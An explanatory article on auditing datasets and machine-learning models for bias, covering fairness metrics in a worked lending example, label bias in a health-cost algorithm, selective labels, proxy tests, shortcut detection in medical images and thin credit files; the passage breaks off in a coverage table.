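# Bias audits of training data and models: finding deficient, insufficient and outdated data

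## What a bias audit examines, and the terms it uses

A bias audit is a documented check of a dataset, or of a machine-learning model built from one, for properties that make it work worse for some groups of people than for others. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, suit a job, fall ill or commit another offence. The models learn from records of past cases, so faults in the records carry over into the estimates. Auditors therefore examine the data as well as the model's results.

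Work on the question began in the 1960s, when psychometricians studied whether educational tests predicted performance at school or work fairly (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, 2018). It reached a wide public in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and reported bias against black defendants. Some laws now rely on audits. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) points to New York City, which requires a yearly audit of automated hiring tools, and to the EU AI Act, which classes recruitment systems as high-risk.

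### From records to decisions

A lender that wants to predict whether an applicant will repay starts with records such as application forms, bank statements and payment histories. Someone must choose which customers to include and what to copy from their records. The result is a dataset, in the simplest case a table with one row per customer. The columns used as the model's inputs, such as income or existing debt, are called *features*. Another column holds the *label*, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, which here is whether the customer repaid.

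A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, for which the law or the auditor forbids unjustified differences between groups. Leaving it out of the lender's table rarely removes that information. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that other features often predict it. For example, a postcode together with a first name can strongly suggest someone's ethnicity. A *proxy* is a feature, or set of features, from which someone could infer a protected attribute.

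The developer then splits the rows. An algorithm fits the model to the *training set*, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels as well as they can. The developer compares different versions on the *validation set* and keeps the best. The *test set* stays out of use until the end, so that it can show how the model performs on people who played no part in building it. (The rules for New York's hiring audits use "test data" in another sense: under New York City's *The Rules of the City of New York*, it means any audit data that did not come from employers' actual use of the tool.)

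The finished model produces a score for each new applicant, usually a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of repayment. The lender then uses the score to make a decision. It may approve everyone who reaches a threshold, say 0.6, or have a loan officer weigh the score with other information. These decisions also determine whose repayments the lender can observe, and so what next year's dataset will contain.

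An auditor can look at any of these steps. In the records, the auditor checks who is missing and how the lender measured each item. In the dataset, the auditor counts the rows for each group, compares the labels with better evidence where any exists, searches for proxies and checks dates. The auditor also checks the split, because a group that is scarce in the dataset will be scarce in the test set too, and a good test result then reveals little about that group. The trained model can be checked with *disaggregated evaluation*, which means reporting performance separately for each group instead of as one average. Finally, the auditor can examine the threshold and how loan officers use the scores in practice.

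*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) notes that external auditors rarely have access to the model's parameters, its training data or the developer's internal documents, and often have to submit test cases and observe the outputs. An auditor can use these outputs to establish that a model treats two groups differently, but will have difficulty finding out why.

Language and image models go through a similar sequence, with an extra stage near the start called pre-training. In *The Gold in Bias*, Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) explain that models in this stage train on massive collections of data with few or no labels, often from the internet, before developers adapt them to particular tasks.

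### Deficient, insufficient and outdated data

"Biased data" is too vague a phrase to act on. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) shows why with an example of two engineers. One notices that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She adds pictures of women until the sexes are equally represented, and the results for women improve. The other has a model based on human assessors' ratings of job candidates, and it rarely marks women as suitable. He also adds many more women to his data, but nothing changes. The smile detector had lacked data about women, whereas the hiring labels recorded what assessors thought of the candidates rather than how qualified the candidates were, so more ratings from the same source added more of the same bias.

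The hiring file is an example of *deficient* data, which measure the wrong thing. Another example is a medical dataset that records the cost of patients' care when the question is how ill they are. This substitution caused errors in one widely used US health algorithm.

The smile photographs were *insufficient* because they held too little information about some groups. Auditors use *underrepresentation* to mean that a group's share of the dataset is smaller than its share of the population the model will serve. *Coverage* refers to whether every relevant combination of characteristics has enough records for training or testing. A group can have poor coverage without being underrepresented. Suresh and Guttag observe that a group making up 5% of both the population and the data may still get a less reliable model, because 5% of the data is not many records.

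Old data are *outdated* only if conditions have since changed in ways that matter to the prediction, so that the people the model is used on differ from those in its training data. Statisticians call that difference *distribution shift*. In Suresh and Guttag's example, data that represented Boston well 30 years ago will probably not reflect the city today.

A dataset can have any one of these faults without the others. The smile photographs could all have been taken last week, and anyone can see whether a face is smiling, so a shortage of women could be their only fault. The hiring file had plenty of women by the end, and its ratings may have been recent, so its only fault could be that the ratings were wrong. A 1990s survey of Boston could have reached every household and recorded every answer correctly, yet still mislead a lender now. Real datasets often combine these faults, but auditors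 need to tell them apart because each needs a different remedy. More data of the same kind will fix a shortage, and recent data will fix staleness, but neither helps when the label itself is wrong. A developer told only that the data are "biased" may well spend money on the wrong remedy.

### Statistical bias and unfairness

A dataset can be free of all three faults and still lead to decisions that many people would call unfair. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "bias" that explain how this happens. *Statistical bias* is a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it currently is, caused by an unrepresentative sample or measurement errors. *Societal bias* is present when the data accurately describe a world containing arrangements that people object to.

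Arrest records can show both kinds of bias. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, arrests overstate that group's offending, which is a statistical problem. Measuring crime perfectly would remove that problem, but crime rates would still reflect social conditions, including decisions about what to define as a crime. A measurement can also be statistically biased without being unfair to anyone, as when bathroom scales read a kilogram too heavy for everybody.

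Calling data or a model biased always requires a comparison. Maghool and Ceravolo treat bias as deviation from a chosen reference, which may be a population, a professional standard or a norm. In 2018 women headed 5% of Fortune 500 companies, and Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for "CEO" should return 5% women. The answer cannot be determined from the data, so an auditor has to state which reference applies, and readers can then disagree with the choice.

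An audit also differs from routine monitoring. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against standards set in advance. Developers also use the word for documented reviews of their own systems, which vary in how independent they are. In monitoring, an operator tracks a running system's approval rates, error counts and incoming data day to day, and receives alerts when something changes. This tracking continues indefinitely and doesn't produce a verdict on the system. If a dashboard shows that both groups' approval rates stayed flat all year, the lender can see that the rates haven't changed but would need an audit to determine whether they were justified to begin with.

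### One lender's file

An invented file of 1,000 past loan applicants illustrates the usual measures. All of them received loans, so the lender knows who repaid. (In practice, lenders learn this only about the people they approved, a problem called *selective labels*.) Group A has 700 applicants, of whom 420 repaid, and Group B has 300, of whom 90 repaid. A group's *base rate* is its share of positive outcomes, in this case repayment, and is 60% for A and 30% for B.

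The lender runs a new model on the file. The model would have approved 400 people in group A, 350 of whom repaid, and 80 in group B, 60 of whom repaid.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | approved ÷ all applicants | 400/700 = 57% | 80/300 = 27% |
| True positive rate | approved repayers ÷ all repayers | 350/420 = 83% | 60/90 = 67% |
| False positive rate | approved defaulters ÷ all defaulters | 50/280 = 18% | 20/210 = 10% |
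| Precision | approved repayers ÷ all approved | 350/400 = 87.5% | 60/80 = 75% |
| Accuracy | correct decisions ÷ all applicants | 580/700 = 83% | 250/300 = 83% |

Accuracy, the figure developers quote most often, is the only row with the same value for both groups. The model wrongly rejects a third of group B's repayers, but it also correctly rejects nearly all of the group's many defaulters, which brings its accuracy for group B up to the other group's level.

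The *selection-rate gap* is the difference between the two selection rates, about 30 percentage points. The *impact ratio* compares the same rates by division. Under New York City's definition, an auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group the tool selects most often, which here gives 0.27 ÷ 0.57, or 0.47. By convention, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) traces this convention to the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The commission is close to dropping decades-old guidelines on unintended discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

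Selection rates don't account for who repaid, and Hardt and colleagues object to them for that reason. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 420 people in A and 90 in B, for an impact ratio of 0.5, far below 0.8. A lender could also equalise the rates by choosing people likely to repay in A and approving people in B more or less at random. To reach 57% in B, it would have to approve 171 people, at least 81 of whom defaulted.

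Hardt and colleagues instead propose *equal opportunity*, which requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. The *equal opportunity gap* is the difference between the two groups' true positive rates, here just under 17 percentage points. The model turns away one in six of the people in group A who would repay, and one in three of those in group B. A stricter condition, *equalised odds*, also requires equal false positive rates. The file does not meet this condition either.

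These measures also have a weakness, because they depend on the labels being correct. If clerks had logged some of group B's repaid loans as defaults, B's base rate and true positive rate could both be wrong, and the auditor could not tell from the file. The selection rates would not change, since they don't use the labels. Mitchell and colleagues give this as one reason for comparing decisions without reference to outcomes, so whether to compare selection rates depends partly on how much the auditor trusts the labels.

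*Precision* measures accuracy from the lender's perspective, as the share of approved people who repay. It is 87.5% in A and 75% in B.

A model is *calibrated* when its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. Calibration concerns the scores, before any threshold turns them into decisions. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) stresses this independence, which makes calibration usable when no fixed decision rule follows from the score. Suppose a model gives 100 applicants in group A and 40 in group B a 0.8 probability of repaying a loan. Calibration within groups requires that about 80 of the 100 and about 32 of the 40 repay. If only 24 of the 40 did, a score of 0.8 would mean a 60% chance of repayment in group B, and a loan officer who noticed would have a reason to treat the two groups' scores differently.

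Unequal precision does not prove poor calibration. If the approved applicants in A mostly scored around 0.9 and those in B around 0.75, precision would differ even if every score were correct. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) notes that, in general, the outcome rate among people scoring above a threshold depends on how each group's scores are spread.

### Why the measures conflict

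The dispute over COMPAS turned on two of these measures. ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, replied that high-risk defendants of both races went on to reoffend at about the same rate. Both findings were correct, and Chouldechova showed that they had to occur together. Writing *p* for the base rate, the quantities obey one equation:

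false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When this rate, *p*, differs between two groups, a model with equal precision for both must have different false positive rates, different false negative rates, or both.

The same equation applies to the lender's file. If the lender improved its model until group B matched group A on precision and the true positive rate, the false positive rate would be 5% in B and 18% in A. If the lender matched both error rates instead, precision would fall to 67% in B, compared with 87.5% in A. The size of the conflict depends on the gap in base rates. If the base rates were 60% and 58% instead of 60% and 30%, matching precision and the true positive rate would produce false positive rates of 18% and 16%.

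Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version for scores. In lending terms, they required calibration within each group, the same average score for repayers in both groups, and the same average score for defaulters in both groups. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) gives a proof that uses only averages, which can be applied to the lender's file. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B. If repayers average *x* in both groups and defaulters average *y*, then 0.6*x* + 0.4*y* = 0.6 and 0.3*x* + 0.7*y* = 0.3. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.3*x* − 0.3*y* = 0.3, so *x* − *y* = 1. Since scores run from 0 to 1, every repayer must score 1 and every defaulter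 0.

Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, found a way around the fairness impossibility theorems. The theorems treat base rates as fixed, whereas people may change their behaviour in response to a decision's consequences. An institution could first equalise error rates and then vary the consequences by group until both groups behave alike. The drawback is that a lender that did this might end up offering two groups different terms for the same approval.

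In most audits the conflict remains, so someone has to choose which measure to prioritise. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) bases the choice on the harm an error causes. When a screening test only triggers a second look, missed cases may matter most, which favours equal false negative rates. A detention decision can lock up someone who would not have offended, which favours equal false positive rates. A physician who reads a clinical score and sets one threshold needs calibration. In the lender's case, an auditor worried about creditworthy people being denied credit would prioritise the equal opportunity gap, but should still publish the other figures so that readers can see what the choice left out.

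Auditors still have to choose among measures of bias, however many they use. Smola and Smola prove that a model can satisfy any finite list of criteria and still violate another one, so long as the two groups' data differ at all. The theorem is strict, because it counts even differences that nobody would object to, but it does rule out certifying a model as fair by checking it against a list. The choice of audit tool can matter as much as the choice of measure. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* applied ten audit tools to the same ten AI models. The tools agreed that bias was present, but their rankings of the models matched no better than chance. The models tended to favour women when a tool made them choose between candidates, but produced male stereotypes when a tool let them write freely.

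## Labels and features that measure the wrong thing

A loan file records repayment almost directly, but most labels are further removed from what people want to predict. A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but it only has records of arrests. A school district wants to know how well a teacher teaches, and uses students' test scores. Data are deficient when the difference between what a column records and what people take it to mean is large enough to affect the prediction.

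### Construct validity

Social scientists have long worked on this gap, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought their vocabulary to machine learning. A *construct* is something that nobody can observe directly, such as teacher effectiveness or the risk of reoffending, so a dataset has to use observable facts to stand in for it. *Construct validity* is the degree to which those facts capture the construct. The developer of COMPAS, for instance, defined reoffending as a new arrest for a misdemeanour or felony within two years. That definition leaves out people who commit crimes without getting caught and includes people whom the police arrest by mistake.

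Even simple quantities such as height and income can be measured wrongly. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites, where men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Averaging thousands of profiles would cancel out random typing errors but not this bias, so any comparison of men's and women's heights would be inaccurate. They also describe the UK's Universal Credit benefit, which calculated a claimant's monthly income from the wages that arrived in a rolling one-month period. Even with accurate payment records, someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit, because the calculation treated both payments as one month's wages.

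Jacobs and Wallach break construct validity into several parts, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) summarises, and an auditor can turn most of them into questions. If arrests are used to measure crime, the auditor can check *content validity* by asking what the measure leaves out, which is every undetected offence. For *convergent validity*, the auditor can ask whether arrests agree with other measures, such as surveys of victims. For *discriminant validity*, the auditor can ask whether arrest numbers also reflect something else, such as how many officers patrol a neighbourhood. The answers depend on what the measure is used for. Medical spending, for example, is a good label for an insurer planning next year's budget but a poor one for a hospital looking for its sickest patients.

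### Predicting cost instead of illness

US health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and many use commercial software to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. Unlike most outside researchers, they had access to the algorithm's inputs, scores and target, as well as the patients' later health. Their main sample was 6,079 black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

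The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Health systems treated the prediction as a measure of need. The researchers found that black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse laboratory results and blood pressure readings.

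Yet the scores were well calibrated for cost. In the top 5% of scores, black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059, so an auditor who tested the model only against its own label would have found almost nothing wrong. This is consistent with the earlier finding because black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research on possible reasons for this gap: barriers such as transport and work commitments, black patients' lower trust in the health system, and how doctors treat them. They did not measure how much each contributes.

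The paper's headline figures, 17.7% and 46.5%, come from a simulation, not a retrained model. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. The researchers replaced white patients above the threshold with black patients below it who had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the black share to 46.5%, which is what it would be on the programme's list if a given score meant the same level of illness in both groups.

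To test the effect of changing the label, the researchers trained three new models, again without race, that differed only in the outcome they predicted. The table shows what each model's top 3% of patients accounted for in data held back from training.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
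| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the black share of the top group, but that group then accounted for somewhat less of the spending. Doctors' judgement had raised the black share much less. Of the patients who actually enrolled, 19.2% were black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled patients at random among those with similar scores.

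The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of health. It relies on diagnoses, and people who see doctors less often tend to receive fewer of them, so the study may have understated how much sicker the black patients were. The programmes are meant to select patients by how much they would benefit from extra care, and illness is only a proxy for that benefit. The study shares health systems' assumption that the sickest patients benefit most.

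### Errors that fall on one group

The hospital's cost figures were accurate, but it was a mistake to use them to represent illness. Other labels measure the right thing but are wrong more often for one group, which is called *label bias*. The errors can come from the measuring instrument. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates the oxygen in the blood, and *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) reports that these devices miss low oxygen about three times as often in black patients as in white ones. Any model that uses the readings will inherit the error. The errors can also come from human judgement. The same article notes that the dermatologists who label skin images for AI training do less well on darker skin.

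An ordinary test can't reveal label bias because it checks the model against the same biased labels. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 100 who are sick. Doctors have diagnosed 80 of the sick people in group A and 50 in group B, and have not diagnosed anyone healthy. A model then reproduces these records exactly. Tested against the records, it has a true positive rate of 100% in both groups, so the equal opportunity gap is zero. Measured against actual illness, it finds 80% of the sick people in A and 50% in B, a gap of 30 percentage points.

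A held-out test set doesn't reveal underdiagnosis, because it comes from the same records. The auditor could notice that the model flags 8% of group A and only 5% of group B, but that gap could reflect a real difference in health, since people in B look healthier in the records. The auditor can't tell from the records alone whether people in B are ill less often or doctors diagnose them less often.

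The auditor therefore needs evidence about illness that is independent of the original diagnoses and collected in the same way for both groups. The evidence must also cover people recorded as healthy, because an auditor who re-examined only the 130 people with a diagnosis would find every label correct.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

In other datasets the label is missing because of an earlier decision. This problem, called *selective labels*, arises wherever an outcome is visible only for people who were approved, tested or policed. It affects lending, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) also lists school and job admissions, health care and bail. A judge can learn whether a defendant commits a crime before trial only by releasing the defendant. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) observes that past detentions therefore hide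 the outcomes that bail risk scores are supposed to predict.

Medical data often depend on whether a doctor ordered a test. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Bias in Burn Care* (2026) cites studies of intensive care in which unequal ordering of laboratory tests, such as lactate measurements, introduced bias into AI models. The bias is worse if a developer labels untested patients as healthy, because some of those labels will be wrong and a group that doctors test less will appear to have less disease.

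Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to people who resemble the missing ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), argue that this often fails when outcomes are recorded only for the cases a decision-maker selected, even if the dataset contains everything the decision-maker knew. For example, a lender that has always turned down applicants without a credit history has no repayment records from such applicants to weight more heavily.

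The direction of the resulting bias is hard to guess. A lender that held group B to a stricter standard would have approved only the group's safest applicants, so their repayment record would make the group as a whole look safer than it is. If the lender had instead approved B's applicants carelessly, the record could make the group look riskier than it is.

### How auditors check labels

**Comparing the label with a second measure** is usually the easiest check, because the second measure may already be in the records. The auditor takes people with the same label or score and compares the second measure across groups, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with chronic conditions. The check can work with little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) applied a method called AEquity to the same health-cost problem, using a racially balanced sample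 of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, to work out which label would be least biased. The second measure should have different sources of error from the first. Comparing costs with the number of hospital visits would have been a weak check, because poor access to care lowers both.

Where no second measure exists, the auditor can pay to have a random sample from each group relabelled. In the thought experiment, 920 people in group A have no diagnosis and 20 of them are sick, while in group B 950 have no diagnosis and 50 are sick. If a panel of doctors thoroughly examined 200 undiagnosed people from each group, it would expect to find about 4 missed cases in A and 10 or 11 in B. Chance would produce a difference that large about one time in ten even if doctors missed cases equally often in both groups, so the auditor would want a bigger sample before drawing a conclusion. The check is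 expensive because missed cases are rare among people with a negative label, so finding enough of them takes a large sample. The panel must work without seeing the original labels, or its members may defer to them.

**Examining disagreement between annotators.** Some labels depend on judgement, such as whether a mole looks malignant. Here the auditor can ask two annotators to label the same items separately and then compare how often they agree in each group. Raw agreement is misleading when a label is rare. Two annotators who each marked 10% of images as malignant at random would still agree on 82% of them, mostly because both would call most images benign. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

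kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

If annotators agreed on 91% of cases and would agree on 82% by chance, kappa would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A lower kappa for one group suggests that its labels are less reliable. A high kappa is weaker evidence that labels are correct, because annotators with the same training can make the same mistake. For example, dermatologists who all learned to diagnose on light skin might agree on the same wrong diagnosis for dark skin.

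Where experts consistently make the same decision about a kind of case, a developer can use their judgement to fill in outcomes that nobody observed, or to check whether a model trained without those outcomes is reliable. De-Arteaga and colleagues' *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a combination of expert decisions and observed outcomes in simulations modelled on child-maltreatment hotlines, where outcomes are visible only for the calls that staff decide to investigate. The combination predicted best in every scenario except the one where the method is known to fail. The method still relies on the experts being right about the cases they agree on, which an auditor may doubt.

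When labels are selective and cases reach decision-makers more or less at random, an auditor can compare the outcomes of strict and lenient decision-makers. Suppose two loan officers each receive 100 applicants from group B. The strict officer approves 30, of whom 27 repay. The lenient officer approves 60, of whom 48 repay. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, about 21 of the other 30 repay, a rate of about 70%. An auditor who saw only the strict officer's file would estimate that group B's applicants repay 90% of the time.

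Both officers reject the remaining 40 people. Anywhere from none to all of them might have repaid, so the group's true repayment rate is between 48% and 88%. The lender could narrow that range by approving a few of them at random. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) shows when comparisons between decision-makers can recover a model's true error rate, and finds that an exact answer requires overly strong assumptions. The simple calculation above also assumes that the officer who is more lenient overall is not stricter about certain applicants, which may be false.

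### Proxies and why deleting the attribute fails

Features can mislead in the same way as labels. A common response to concerns about discrimination is to delete the protected attribute, an approach known as *fairness through unawareness*. Kusner and Loftus criticise it in a 2020 article that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in their course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. A parole algorithm that leaves out ethnicity might still use the number of previous offences, which can reflect decades of biased policing. Developers must then choose between discarding nearly all their data and keeping data they know to be biased.

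Deleting the attribute fails to remove bias because the model may reconstruct the attribute from proxies, and because the label may be biased regardless of the features, as it was in the health-cost algorithm.

To test for proxies, the auditor trains a model to predict the protected attribute from all the other features and measures its accuracy on rows it has not seen. The auditor then compares that accuracy with the baseline of always guessing the largest group. If 70% of applicants belong to group A, always guessing "A" is right 70% of the time, so 72% accuracy would be weak evidence of a proxy. If the model clearly beats the baseline, the auditor can remove features in turn to find out which ones carry information about the attribute.

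Testing all the features at once matters because an auditor who looked at each column separately could see only weak associations, even when the columns together predict the group accurately. For example, if two groups are of equal size and a yes-or-no feature is "yes" for 70% of one and 30% of the other, guessing the group from that feature alone is right 70% of the time. With three such features that vary independently within each group, a majority vote is right 78% of the time, and with nine it is right 90% of the time.

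If the features can be used to predict an attribute such as sex, a lending model could infer it from them, but it may not do so. The features may also be legitimate. Income, for example, may help to predict both sex and repayment, and a lender has an obvious reason to ask about it. The auditor still has to judge whether there is a good reason to include each proxy.

### Shortcuts in medical data

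Images have no column headings for an auditor to check, and a model may use anything in the pixels that happens to accompany the diagnosis. Such a feature is called a *shortcut*. The Jerusalem Post, in *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026), describes a skin cancer model that learned to associate malignancy with the pen marks clinicians make on skin. It produced 40% more false positives when marks were present. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) gives the example of images from two clinics, one of which treated mainly high-risk patients, used its own camera and often placed a ruler beside the lesion. A model trained on these images could learn to associate rulers with cancer, then fail on a photograph taken at home with a phone.

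Shortcuts are hard to catch because the test images come from the same clinics as the training images and contain the same cues, such as rulers. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (2024) compared ordinary test results with performance on outside data, using 13 clinical datasets and more than 200,000 patients. The ordinary tests overstated accuracy by 20% on average.

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool that looks for shortcuts in a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration built the tool, which estimates two quantities for every recorded attribute, including technical ones such as image size.

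*Utility* measures how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. The tool calculates it as the mutual information between the two, H(Y) − H(Y|A), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute A is known. A ruler that appears equally often beside harmless and malignant lesions, for example, has no utility. *Detectability* measures how well a model can predict the attribute from the image. The tool estimates it by training a model to do this and comparing the predictions with the true values, much as in the proxy test. If a clinic leaves no trace in its images, it is not detectable. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both utility and detectability are high.

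If one clinic sees more cancer, a model in the proxy test could predict the clinic just by detecting cancer. G-AUDIT therefore trains separate models for malignant and benign cases when the disease determines what the image looks like. It doesn't do this when the features help cause the outcome, as when a patient's condition leads to death, because looking only at people with the same outcome can then create false associations. Among patients who died, for example, those without wounds are more likely to have had a serious disease, even if wounds and disease are unrelated in general.

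Drenkow and colleagues ran the tool on ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 skin images. It identified the year of collection and the image's original height and width as the greatest risks, with utility around 0.05 and detectability above 0.86. These attributes are probably proxies for the camera or clinic. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions, so the model must have picked up subtler traces. Age had a utility of 0.035 but a detectability of only 0.11, and skin colour had a utility of zero.

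To estimate how much harm a utility as low as 0.05 could do, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images, varied how closely it tracked the diagnosis, and tested the resulting models on images where the relationship was reversed. At the utility levels found in the real data, the AUC fell by about 0.2. (The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.) This is a worst case because it assumes that the mark is always visible and the reversal is complete. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which introduced an earlier version of the method, supports the method more directly. In experiments with hundreds of models and artifacts planted in medical images, the screening reliably picked out even nearly invisible artifacts that biased the models.

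G-AUDIT also works on text and tables. In 5,201 excerpts from medical notes that researchers had labelled for stigmatising language, clinical specialty was more strongly associated with the label than the patient's race or sex was in two of three tasks. Racial or sex disparities could still exist, because specialty overlapped with both. All the obstetrics patients were women, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were black. In 34,386 intensive care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values. A missing test result can reflect a doctor's decision as well as how ill the patient was.

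The tool flags attributes for people to investigate. A feature that really causes the disease will also score highly on both measures, so someone with medical knowledge has to separate legitimate signs from accidents of data collection. The tool can also rank only recorded attributes, so it will miss rulers unless the dataset notes which pictures contain one. A low score for an attribute rules out only one kind of problem. Skin colour had no utility in the ISIC images, but the collection could still contain too few pictures of dark skin for a model to learn from.

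## Too little data about some groups

A group's share of a dataset can be a poor guide to whether the group has enough records. If 2% of a lender's five million past customers are over 75, the lender has 100,000 records about them, which is enough to fit and test most credit models. If 30% of the 200 patients a clinic has photographed have dark skin, the clinic has only 60 such photographs. If one in ten of those shows a melanoma, a model has six examples of melanoma on dark skin to learn from.

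Information can also be scarce within each record. A lender knows little about a customer whose only credit history is one card opened last year, and adding another 100,000 customers with equally short histories would not give the lender more information about any of them.

### Thin credit files

Lenders call a credit record with few accounts or a short history a *thin file*. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured how much thin files matter, using credit records for 50 million US consumers. They examined how well a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted default among people who applied for mortgages. Rejected applicants had no mortgage to default on, so the researchers checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, over the next two years. The score's AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants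 than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. (The researchers inferred minority status from names and addresses.)

One possible explanation for the gap is that minority and low-income people make up too little of the training data. To test this, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, of whom 22.9% belonged to a minority and 28.3% had low incomes, or more than 80,000 people in each group. They then reweighted the data so that the groups counted equally, and also fitted a separate model to each group. Neither change affected the gap much.

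The contents of the files mattered far more. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts, and about twice as likely to have a serious past default, which made later defaults harder to predict. By a rough calculation, differences in file thickness, default history and types of account explained 46% to 53% of the AUC gaps. Most of the unexplained gap was among people who had never defaulted, and adding records of payday loans did not reduce it. Blattner and Nelson suggest that minority and low-income workers have less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder to predict from any credit file.

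In one model of mortgage lending, making credit scores equally precise across groups would shrink the gaps in approval rates by up to half. Thin credit files also tend to stay thin, because people who can't get credit don't build the history that would help them get it later.

*Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025), written for the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, estimates that 2.7% of US adults had no credit record in 2020. Another 9.8% had a record that a standard scoring model could not score, because the record was out of date or held too little information. The bureau's earlier estimate, that 11% of adults had no record in 2010, was too high because the sample left out people whose records contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. The correction lowered the 2010 figure to 5.8%.

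Definitions of a thin file vary. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) applies the term to 25 million adults who have a record but no score. Blattner and Nelson's much wider definition includes anyone who has had fewer than nine accounts or has less than ten years of history.

*Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows that poor information can harm one group more than others even when it is equally poor for everyone. If recorded incomes contain random errors, a model fitted to them relies less on income, and its predictions move closer to the overall average. Prediction errors are then largest for groups whose true values are far from that average. Small groups are especially at risk because they have little influence on the average.

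### Counting every combination

A dataset can have plenty of women and plenty of older people but hardly any older women. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) presents a systematic way to find such gaps. It defines a *pattern* as a description that fixes some attributes and leaves the others open, such as "women in the west, of any age". A pattern's *coverage* is the number of records that match it, and the pattern is *uncovered* if that number is below a chosen threshold. An uncovered pattern is *maximal* if it becomes covered whenever any one of its conditions is dropped. An auditor needs to list only the maximal patterns, because every more specific version of an uncovered pattern is also uncovered.

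Suppose a lender has 1,000 past applicants, sorted by sex, age and region, and sets the threshold at 30.

| Applicants | North | South | East | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 60 | 55 | 12 | 33 |
| Women 30–59 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
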